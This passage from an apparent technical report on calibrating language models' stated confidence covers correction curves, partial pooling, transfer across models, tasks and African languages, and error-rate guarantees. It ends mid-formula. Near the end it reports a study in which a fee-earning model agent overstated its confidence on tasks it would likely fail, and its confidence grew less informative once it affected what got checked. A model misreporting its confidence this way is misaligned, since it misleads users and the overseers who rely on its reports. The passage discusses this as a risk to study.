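Another approach is to calibrate a chat model against its own base model, whose token probabilities are usually more accurate. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to do this without marked answers and tests it on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5 families. However, the method needs token probabilities from both models, and base models' written percentages are too poorly calibrated to use as a standard instead.

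A developer can also build the correction during training. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a small predictor learns from the answers that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B produce during reinforcement learning, which the training process already marks as right or wrong. What the predictor learned early in training remained useful for later versions of the model. This suggests that a correction can outlast some further training, at least if it uses the model's internal activity, which an outside deployer cannot access.

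### Moving a curve from one model to another

In August 2026, researchers at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, tested what happens when a deployer uses a curve from an unrelated model. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, they fitted curves for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on math problems, then applied each model's curve to the other without refitting it. The easy problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the hard ones from GSMHard, a more difficult version. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer.

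| Curve from | Applied to | Problems | Uncorrected ECE | Change, isotonic | Change, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama | Hard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |
| Llama | Qwen | Hard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen | Llama | Easy | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama | Qwen | Easy | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |

(The paper labels the last column Platt scaling, but it states that for this confidence measure the researchers used temperature scaling.)

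On the hard problems, the borrowed isotonic curves worked nearly as well as the models' own. Llama's ECE fell to 0.095 with Qwen's curve and 0.064 with its own. Both models were extremely overconfident on these problems, so almost any large reduction in confidence would have helped.

On the easy problems, Qwen's curve made Llama's confidence far worse. Qwen was right 93.8% of the time, and its average token probability was almost exactly 100%. Answers with a slightly lower probability were rare, and the curve apparently gave them very low confidence. Llama's token probabilities averaged about 99%, so many of its right answers fell into that range. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero on nearly every answer.

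This also casts doubt on one of the improvements. On the hard problems, the borrowed temperature probably pushed Llama's confidence close to zero as well. Llama got 35% of them right, and zero is closer to that than the original 97% was, so the lower ECE doesn't mean the corrected values were usable.

The experiment covers one pair of models and one kind of question, and stated confidence behaves differently from token probabilities. Models state round numbers such as 90 and 95, so a difference between 99% and 100% would rarely matter as much. But stated confidence has the same basic problem, because a curve is reliable only in the range where the original model gave many answers, and another model may give most of its answers outside that range.

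### One predictor for eight models

The strongest evidence against keeping models separate comes from Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They trained one version on the marked answers of eight models from several families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained eight other versions, each on about 10,000 marked answers from a single model.

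The shared predictor was better for all eight models. On average, it was 2.22 percentage points more accurate at judging whether an answer was right, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. But it wasn't always better calibrated. On MMLU questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than the separate predictor's for Llama3.1-8B's answers (0.023 versus 0.017) and lower for Gemma3-27B's (0.029 versus 0.037).

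The predictor also worked for models whose answers were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it beat a predictor trained on that model's own answers, with an ECE of 0.017 against 0.026. For Qwen3-32B, the two were about equal. A deployer with such a predictor could add a new model without marking any of its answers, at least for familiar kinds of question. On a new question set, the predictor's ECE was above 0.10 until the researchers added a correction curve.

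Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict each other's success as well as their own. When the predictors were given both the questions and the answers, Qwen was more accurate than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were right, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself. When they were given only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting Llama's success. If models had private information about their own reliability, Llama should have had an advantage in at least one of these tests.

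These results don't support sharing a simple correction curve across models, because Xiao and colleagues' predictor receives much more information. A correction curve's only input is a confidence score, so a shared curve must adjust a score of 90% the same way for every model. The predictor receives the question, the full answer and the name of the model that wrote it. It can use its own knowledge to recognize a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. It can also learn from an answer's phrasing and from the kinds of question each model tends to get wrong.

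The model's name was still useful. In a version of the predictor that saw only the chosen option rather than the full answer, removing the name reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. A predictor trained on one model alone reached 74.5%, so learning from several models helped even without their names, but the names accounted for more than half of the total gain.

The shared predictor also needs much more data and computation. It was trained on roughly 80,000 marked answers, while Shen fitted each curve on 200, and the deployer must run a second model on every answer. If the deployer has the resources for this, the shared predictor can improve the ranking of answers, which a correction curve can't do. At an error rate of 5%, it let the system answer 10.8% more questions than a separate predictor did.

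### Partial pooling

A deployer doesn't have to choose between a model's own record and its family's. Partial pooling starts from the group average and moves toward the model's own results as marked answers accumulate. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives the standard formula, which for a success rate at one confidence level becomes

$$\hat p = w\,p_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{family}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}, \qquad V = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

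Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true success rates within the family, and $V$ is the uncertainty from having only $n$ marked answers. The weight $w$ on the model's own record is close to 1 if the family members differ widely or the model has many marked answers.

Suppose the models in a family are right 70% of the time overall when they state 90% confidence, with a spread of 10 percentage points between models. The last two columns show the typical error of each estimate, in percentage points.

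| Marked answers | Weight on own record | Error, own record only | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none available | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

If a new model is right on 14 of its first 25 answers, or 56%, the estimate is 0.54 × 56% + 0.46 × 70%, or about 62%. If it is still right 56% of the time after 200 answers, the family average adds almost nothing and the estimate falls to about 57%. In this example, the model's own record becomes a better guide than the family average after 21 answers, which is where $V$ equals $\tau^2$.

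The spread also has to be estimated from data, usually by taking the variance of the members' observed success rates and subtracting the variance expected from chance. With three or four models in a family, that estimate is very rough. The spread can also be much larger than 10 points. The accuracies of the five Qwen2.5 models on Shen's science questions have a standard deviation of about 23 points. With that spread, a new member's own record would get a weight of 0.86 after 25 answers.

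Partial pooling can be dangerous when a model is much worse than its relatives. If the new model in the example were really right only 40% of the time, the estimate after 25 answers would average about 54%, 14 points too high. Such an outlier is plausible, given the large difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite. A deployer who worries more about excessive trust than about unnecessary checks can assume a larger spread among related models, which gives the new model's own record more weight.

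### Pooling a whole curve

The same idea applies to the slope and offset of a Platt curve. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) gives a method for groups of data that a deployer could use for models. It first fits a shared curve with slope $a_0$ and offset $b_0$, then fits each model's own $a_m$ and $b_m$ by minimizing

$$\text{log loss on model } m\text{'s answers} + \lambda\bigl[(a_m-a_0)^2 + (b_m-b_0)^2\bigr].$$

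The second term penalizes distance from the shared curve. A large $\lambda$ keeps the model's curve close to the shared one, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the model a fully separate curve. The log loss is summed over marked answers, so it outweighs the penalty as those answers accumulate.

The slope benefits most from borrowing, because a model that nearly always states 95% provides very little information about it. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI judges, which score texts against written criteria. Five human scores on one criterion barely constrain the slope, but pooling across criteria makes it possible to estimate. If the slope for a criterion is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores on that criterion have almost no relation to human ones, and the paper advises examining the prompt instead of continuing to correct the scores.

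Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, studied how much pooling can achieve in theory. In their setting, one system gives probabilities for $m$ different yes/no questions, with $n$ marked examples of each, and every question has its own correction curve. If the curves have the same shape and differ only by upward or downward shifts of at most $\tau$, the best achievable squared error grows in proportion to

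$$(mn)^{-2/3} + \min\{\tau^2,\ 1/n\}.$$

The first term is the error from estimating the common shape, using all $mn$ examples. The second is the error from each curve's own shift, which the method can either ignore or estimate from that curve's $n$ examples. With 300 questions and 16 examples of each, and ignoring constant factors, the shape adds an error of about 0.0035 and the shift at most 0.06. A curve fitted to 16 examples alone would have an error of about 0.16.

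They advise pooling the shape first, then correcting each curve, and leaving out the correction when the differences are smaller than about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 20 percentage points with 25 marked answers and 7 points with 200. They also recommend choosing the amount of correction once for the whole group. When they chose the method separately for each question in simulations, the error was typically about 2.5 times that of the best method, and 14.6 times in the worst case. With one choice for the whole group, the error was never more than 1.4 times that of the best method.

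Two of Li and Yang's assumptions fail for language models. Their theory requires the outputs to follow the same distribution in every group, but one model may nearly always state 95% while another may use the whole scale. It also assumes a continuous range of outputs rather than a few round numbers. Li and Yang list both cases as open problems. Their guarantee covers only the average error across the group, so it doesn't limit the error for a single model that differs from the rest.

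Raj tested partial pooling by using a reward model's output to predict how 1,394 people had rated AI replies from 0 to 100. People use such scales differently, much as models do. One line shared by everyone gave a typical error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced that error by 7.02%, and partially pooled lines reduced it by 8.58%. Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the raters separately, even though some had only six ratings. In a related test with reward models built on three Llama models, partial pooling made predictions worse for two of them.

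*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a more automated version of the idea: a single calibrator, trained on three language models and ten sets of questions and intended for use on unfamiliar models. The calibrator uses a running record of the model's recent successes and failures. During training, its predictions count only from the sixth answer onward, which forces it to learn from that record instead of memorizing which tasks are usually easy.

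### How many marked answers does a curve need?

About 50 marked answers are often enough to clearly improve calibration. In the math experiments at RBC Borealis, curves fitted on 50 examples substantially reduced calibration error. Shen and colleagues found that an ordinary temperature had to be fitted on about 30 marked answers to match their auxiliary network, which used none from the new subject. Both results are for token probabilities.

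The 200 answers that Jianru Shen used for each curve are a reasonable target for stated confidence. With Platt scaling, they gave an average ECE of about 0.05 across all 22 combinations, some of which is just chance in the test set. To estimate a success rate of about 70% to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes 81 marked answers, and to within 5 points takes 323:

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{\text{margin}}\right)^2.$$

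These numbers apply to each confidence level separately. If a model gives nearly every answer at 95% confidence, 323 marked answers will be enough to estimate its accuracy at that level well, but the rest of the curve will remain uncertain. That may be acceptable, since the deployer will rarely need the rest.

Fitting a curve takes more marked answers for easy questions than for hard ones. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 200 answers, and those ten are the evidence of when its confidence is misplaced. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that curves for hard problems improved after fewer examples, and suggests selecting more of the wrong answers for the calibration set. A deployer who does this must weight the answers to restore their true proportions, or the curve will understate the model's accuracy.

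Guaranteeing an error rate takes many more marked answers than estimating one. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, with 95% certainty. With 200 marked answers, Shen found a threshold for a 20% limit in only three of the 22 combinations, and for a 10% limit in none. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of the science questions, but 200 answers weren't enough to establish that its error rate was below 10%.

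### When one system compares several models

Separate curves matter most when a system uses confidence to choose between models. Suppose two models disagree on an answer. Model A's confidence is 80%, and its answers at that level are right 85% of the time. Model B's confidence is 95%, but its answers at that level are right only 60% of the time. A system that takes the more confident answer will choose B. A shared curve that rises with confidence can't fix this, because it will always give 95% a higher value than 80%. Separate curves would correct A's confidence to 85% and B's to 60%, so the system would choose A.

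A rising curve keeps one model's answers in the same order, but giving each model its own curve can reorder a queue that combines answers from several models. In the first section's example, Models A and B each stated 90% confidence on a thousand answers, but A was right on 88% of its answers and B on 55%. With the original numbers, every answer is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. Separate corrections rank A's answers above B's and raise the AUROC to 0.70, although neither model has become better at recognizing its own mistakes.

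Systems that pass a question from one model to another depend on each model having its own curve. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that asks a model for an answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and either stops or consults another model. The system uses the corrected probability as a common scale, so that one threshold means the same thing for every model. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses the difference in confidence between a small and a large model to decide which should answer. Applying temperature scaling beforehand raised accuracy on every language dataset tested, for the same share of questions sent to the small model.

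Choosing the highest corrected value also adds error, because it favors models whose curves happen to overestimate their accuracy. If two models are both right 70% of the time and each curve is based on 25 marked answers, the higher of the two estimates will be about 5 points too high on average. With 200 marked answers per model, the excess falls to about 2 points.

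## Does a curve hold for other questions, languages and prompts?

A correction curve usually needs refitting when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. A model that states 90% confidence on nearly everything will be right more often on easy questions than on hard ones, so its 90% needs a different correction for each. Changing the language can have the same effect. A new prompt or a long conversation can also change the confidence the model states.

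### Does the task matter more than the model?

In Shen's study, the same model needed very different corrections on two sets of questions. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the ARC-Challenge science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 8.94 turns a stated 90% into 56%. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperature was 3.24 on ARC-Challenge and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

Choosing temperatures by question set alone barely reduced the error in the same study, although these figures might suggest fitting one curve per task and using it for every model. The published accuracies help explain why. Two models picked at random from the eleven differ in accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points on the science questions and 23 on TruthfulQA, while a single model's accuracy differs by an average of 17 points between the two sets. Since all the models state similar confidence, the gap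 between confidence and accuracy depends somewhat more on the model than on the task.

That result depends on the very small models in the study. Among the four models with at least 7 billion parameters, the average gap between two models is 8 points on the science questions and 14 on TruthfulQA, while the gap between the two sets for a single model is 20 points. For deployers choosing among a few capable models, the task may well matter more than which model they use.

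Shen also tested whether a confidence threshold set on one task works on another. For five models, Shen set a threshold for a 20% error limit on the science questions and then applied it to TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the results when Shen first gave each question set its own temperature.

| Model | Answers accepted | Error rate | Accepted, own temperatures | Error rate, own temperatures |
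|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none accepted |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Four had thresholds so low that they accepted nearly every answer. That was acceptable on the science questions, but these models were wrong much more often on TruthfulQA.

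Separate temperatures brought only Gemma3-12B close to the limit. Gemma3-4B's temperature of 57.8 leaves its confidence in every answer close to 50%, so no answer reached the threshold. Llama3.1-8B's confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, so no temperature could have helped it much.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Much of the difference between tasks is difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance.

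One of their tests, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual chance from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%.

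Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose average confidence $c$ depends on accuracy $a$ along a straight line with slope $k$:

$$c = c_0 + k a, \qquad c - a = c_0 - (1-k)\,a.$$

If $k$ is below 1, overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises and eventually turns into underconfidence. The two LifeEval results give a $k$ of about 0.56 and a $c_0$ of about 0.29, so confidence and accuracy would match at about 66%.

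How much overconfidence rises with difficulty varies greatly between models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each added point of difficulty, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's rose by only 0.05 points. The average rise was 0.17 points for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. A curve for a model like DeepSeek-R1 may therefore hold over a wider range of difficulty than a curve for one like Claude Haiku 3.

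LifeEval is a favorable test in one respect, because each question shows how hard it is, whereas a model asked for an obscure fact has to recognize the difficulty on its own. On ordinary question sets, most models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading passages from the SAT, a US college admission test. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. This last result is weaker evidence, because only 86 of the 230 logic problems remained after the researchers dropped every question for which at least one model gave no usable reply.

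### Moving a curve between difficulty levels

The hard-easy effect explains why a curve fitted on hard questions can make confidence less accurate on easy ones. Suppose a model always states 90% and is right on 50% of hard questions and 88% of easy ones. The curve fitted on hard questions lowers 90% to 50%, which increases the error on easy questions from 2 percentage points to 38. The curve fitted on easy questions lowers 90% to 88%, so the error on hard questions only falls from 40 points to 38.

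The RBC Borealis experiment in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found a similar imbalance. Besides swapping curves between two models, the researchers applied each model's curve for easy math problems (GSM8K) to hard ones (GSMHard), and the reverse. They again used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before correction, with each borrowed curve, and with an isotonic curve fitted on the matching dataset.

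| Model | Curve from | Applied to | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Borrowed isotonic | Borrowed temperature | Own isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Hard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | Easy | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | Hard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | Easy | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |

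The curves from easy problems reduced the error on hard ones in every case, but much of the error remained. The curves from hard problems increased the error on easy ones in three of four cases. In the fourth, Qwen's temperature slightly improved its calibration.

Changes in ECE don't show whether a curve leaves a model overconfident or underconfident, and overconfidence is more dangerous. With the isotonic curve from easy problems, Llama's average corrected confidence on hard problems was probably about 76%, but it was right on only 35% of them. An overseer using that curve would accept many wrong answers, even though the curve improved measured calibration. With the curve from hard problems, Llama's average corrected confidence on easy problems was probably about 47%, but it was right on 82% of them. That underconfidence wastes reviewers' time but lets fewer errors through.

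Borrowed curves helped more consistently in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three language models judge how confident each reply's wording sounded. They fitted Platt curves to those judgments for five models on three question sets, applied each curve to the other two sets, and rewrote the replies to express the corrected confidence. Every transfer between sets reduced calibration error on average. The reduction averaged about 26% with a borrowed curve and 40% with a curve from the same set.

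Yeh and colleagues note that a borrowed curve can help when the model's confidence is wrong in the same direction on both sets of questions, though the math results show that this isn't always enough. Llama was overconfident on both the easy and the hard problems, but far more so on the hard ones, so the curve from the hard problems lowered its confidence too much on the easy ones. A deployer who has to borrow a curve should therefore compare the model's accuracy on the two tasks, which takes fewer marked answers than fitting a new curve.

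### African languages

Translating a question can make it much harder for a model, even though the correct answer stays the same. Grimbly's November 2026 study compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option questions that professional translators produced from an English test. In the main comparison, seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Their token probabilities also ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably, with an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.54 in the African languages and 0.71 in English.

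There are two possible explanations for this gap. The models' confidence may be less informative in African languages, or the questions may simply be harder for them there, and confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English too. Grimbly tried to separate these explanations by changing which English questions to compare:

- Giving harder English questions more weight, until English accuracy matched African accuracy, reduced the gap from 0.216 to 0.001.
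- Comparing questions of equal difficulty in English left a gap of 0.12 to 0.20. One measure of difficulty was how often 5,226 other models got the English version wrong.

The study can't show whether the remaining gap comes from weaker confidence or harder questions, because even in the second comparison the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty. Either way, confidence is a poor guide for an overseer deciding which African-language answers to accept.

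Grimbly measured the practical effect by accepting each model's most confident answers first, for as long as the error rate among the accepted answers was no higher than the model's error rate in English. On average, this rule accepted answers to only 7.6% of the African-language questions. That figure may be too high, because Grimbly used the marked answers to choose the threshold.

Low accuracy would limit coverage even if confidence ranked the answers perfectly. Let $a_E$ be a model's accuracy in English and $a_L$ its accuracy in the other language. A perfect ranking would put every right answer first, and the overseer could then accept wrong answers until they made up a share $1-a_E$ of the total. The largest possible coverage is

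$$\frac{a_L}{1-(1-a_E)} = \frac{a_L}{a_E}.$$

This limit averaged 50.8% in Grimbly's results, so accuracy accounts for about half of the lost coverage and poor ranking for most of the rest.

Fitting a separate Platt curve for each model and language lowered the ECE of token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage stayed at about 7.5%, because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the answers. A separate curve is still worthwhile, because it shows the overseer how unreliable the answers are.

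The accuracy gap between English and the African languages grew from 25 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 43 in Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. If stated confidence stays about the same across languages, an English curve would be a worse guide to the larger model's accuracy in the African languages. Machine-translating the questions into English helped the eight smaller models Grimbly tested, but it closed only about a quarter of the ranking gap at equal English difficulty.

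### Prompts, altered text and conversations

A model can state a different confidence in the same answer when the prompt asks for it differently. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence in fixed answers, using seven versions of the request. These used different number scales, replaced "confidence" with "probability" or "certainty", or asked for a phrase such as "almost certain". For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's confidence ranged from 5% to 95%. Stated confidence was more sensitive to the prompt than any of the four other confidence measures they tested.

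Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA and found much less sensitivity than Xia and colleagues did. Accuracy changed by no more than four points, and median stated confidence stayed between 90% and 95%. The results may differ because Xia and colleagues also changed the scale and the form of the reply. Shen's result suggests that a small edit may leave a curve usable, but Shen tried only one alternative prompt, so a deployer should still test an edited prompt on marked answers before reusing the curve.

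Unusual input text can also weaken a correction. Khan and Misri tested Laya, the small model that chooses among listed options, on questions they had altered in ways such as adding typing errors or cutting off the second half. Putting everything in capital letters did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram curve fitted on clean text reduced that error to 0.169, and one fitted on the altered text reduced it to 0.116. The clean-text curve therefore achieved 63% of the reduction that the new curve did. This percentage may differ for stated confidence.

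A user can persuade a model to abandon a right answer without making it less confident. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three models trivia questions and then replied with a message meant to change their answers. The ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.220 for the first answer to 0.417 for the second for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.264 to 0.309 for Gemma2-9B. A curve fitted on first answers would therefore be much less reliable after a challenge, at least for the Llama model.

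Neutral follow-up questions seem to matter less, though the evidence is thin. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three commercial models to elaborate on their answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points on average, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed by less than one point. The study used only 15 questions per model, a third of them open-ended, so it can't show whether calibration changed.

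### What to record with each curve

A deployer should label each curve with the model version, task, language and prompt, and the software should not apply the curve automatically when any of these differ. The model label should include settings such as reasoning effort. The prompt label should include the full text, the confidence scale, and the point in the conversation where the model is asked for its confidence.

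The task label should include the source of the questions and the model's accuracy on them, as well as the subject. Both problem sets in the RBC Borealis experiment are "math", but Llama's accuracy on them differed by 47 points. If a service receives both easy and hard questions and can tell them apart beforehand, each group should have its own curve.

With a separate curve for each combination, three models, four tasks and two languages would require 24 curves, or 4,800 marked answers at 200 per curve. Partial pooling can reduce that number by combining results across one model's tasks, as it does across related models. Until a combination has enough marked answers of its own, the deployer can use the lowest corrected value that the model's other curves give for the same stated confidence. This will probably send reviewers more answers than necessary, and it offers no protection if the new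 task is harder than all the others.

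## What can a correction curve not repair?

A correction curve can't show an overseer which of a model's answers are wrong. It shows how many are wrong at each level of stated confidence, which is enough to plan checking and sometimes to guarantee an error rate. An overseer can pick out the wrong answers only if the model states lower confidence in them than in the right ones, and a rising curve doesn't change that ranking. The curve also fails if the model starts stating confidence differently once the number has consequences, and it doesn't change how people interpret the number.

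### Why the ranking stays the same

Shen proves this for every strictly rising curve $g$, meaning one that always gives a higher stated confidence a higher corrected value.

1. Take any two answers $i$ and $j$. Because $g$ is strictly rising, $g(p_i) > g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$, and the corrected values tie exactly when the stated ones do.
2. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one and counts only which has the higher confidence, or whether they tie. Every comparison comes out as before, so AUROC is the same.
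3. An overseer who accepts answers with $p_i \ge \tau$ accepts the same ones as an overseer who accepts those with $g(p_i) \ge g(\tau)$. The same answers have the same coverage and the same risk, so correction neither adds nor removes a choice.

Temperature scaling always meets the condition, and Platt scaling meets it when the slope is positive. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.90 before correction accepts the same four answers as a threshold of 0.75 after it.

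Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it merges confidence levels. In the earlier example, the model was right on ten of 20 answers at 80 and six of ten at 70. Merging the two levels removes the backward ranking, but it only raises the AUROC for those 30 answers from 0.455 to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### How many errors, and which ones

Suppose Models C and D each give 1,000 answers, get 800 right and are perfectly calibrated. Model C's confidence is 80% on every answer. Model D's is 95% on 700 answers, of which 665 are right, and 45% on the other 300, of which 135 are right. A reviewer with time for 300 checks will find about 60 of Model C's 200 errors, as many as random picks would find. The same reviewer will find 165 of Model D's 200 errors by checking the answers with 45% confidence. No correction curve can make Model C as useful as Model D, because it must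 give all of Model C's answers the same corrected value.

In *System Switch* (2026), researchers passed fast models' least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model and compared the resulting accuracy with that from passing on random decisions. Choosing by confidence improved on random choice only for the fast models whose confidence was informative. It made no difference for two others, although they were the most accurate of the models without special training.

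Good discrimination between reliable and doubtful decisions isn't enough if the second opinion is worse than the first. One specially trained model's confidence picked out its doubtful decisions better than chance, but passing decisions to the reasoning model never raised accuracy because the reasoning model was weaker.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

An overseer who can't tell which accepted answers are wrong may still want a limit on how many are. Shen gets one from the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on an error rate estimated from a sample. Suppose $n$ answers in the calibration set meet the threshold and $k$ of them are wrong. The bound is the error rate $R$ that solves

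$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} R^{\,j} (1-R)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $R$. The deployer chooses $\delta$, the tolerated chance that the guarantee is false. In Shen's study, $\delta$ is 5%.

With no errors in the sample, the equation becomes $(1-R)^n = \delta$. A 10% limit requires $0.9^n$ to be at most 0.05. Since $0.9^{28}$ is 0.052 and $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047, the deployer needs 29 accepted answers, all correct.

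That number holds for a threshold fixed in advance. In practice, a deployer tries every confidence level the model uses and keeps the threshold that accepts the most answers. Each candidate may look safer than it is by luck, so trying more candidates makes this more likely to happen. Shen therefore divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, $0.9^n$ must be at most 0.0025, which takes 57 answers.

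| Wrong answers in the sample | Accepted answers needed, fixed threshold | Accepted answers needed, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 57 |
| 1 | 46 | 79 |

Suppose a threshold chosen from 20 candidates accepts all 200 answers in a calibration set. The bound then supports a 10% limit on the error rate only if eight or fewer answers are wrong, and a 20% limit only if 24 or fewer are. A model therefore needs an observed error rate of about 4% or lower for the 10% guarantee, and about 12% or lower for the 20% one.

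This explains why none of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set earned a 10% guarantee and only three earned a 20% one:

| Model and questions | Answers accepted | Error rate among them | Error rate on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On the science questions, the thresholds accepted nearly every answer, so the guarantee mostly reflects the models' accuracy. Filtering by confidence made a real difference only on TruthfulQA, where leaving out the less confident answers cut the error rate by a third. In Shen's example from that set, Qwen2.5-14B stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer about domestic-violence law. The curve lowered this to 69.6%, just below the 70.2% threshold, so the answer went to a human.

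Whether a model gets a guarantee also depends partly on luck. Gemma3-12B was more accurate on the science questions than Qwen2.5-7B but got no guarantee. A model with Gemma3-12B's error rate of 10.8% would make more than 24 errors in a sample of 200 about a quarter of the time.

A rising correction curve leaves the accepted answers unchanged, so a threshold on the uncorrected confidence gives the same guaranteed limit on the error rate. The guarantee requires new questions to come from the same source as the calibration set. It covers accepted answers as a group, so the error rate on one subject can be far above the limit.

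### When the number decides what gets checked

A curve fitted on past answers is reliable only if the model keeps stating confidence in the same way. That may change when a deployer starts using the stated confidence to decide which answers get checked, since it may not have had that consequence before.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a language model in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user sees the agent's stated confidence before deciding whether to give it the task or do it herself. In one experiment, the prompt gave the model its true chance of success, so it couldn't be honestly mistaken. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail.

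In another experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice math questions.

| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

A curve fitted on the direct answers would have corrected the top group to about 87%, which is 13 points too high in the game. A new curve could fix that, but it couldn't restore the lost separation between right and wrong answers. Arghal and colleagues also estimated how much the misstatements in the first experiment reduced the benefit to users. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the benefit an honest agent would have brought. A user who knew exactly how the model misstated its confidence could have recovered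 less than a third of that loss.

Their theory gives a reason to expect overstatement. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would blame a failure on bad luck. An agent could then overstate without penalty, so honesty can't last in the two-round version of the game.

The main evidence against worrying comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models that a right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points. A model with confidence $c$ should then answer only if

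$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

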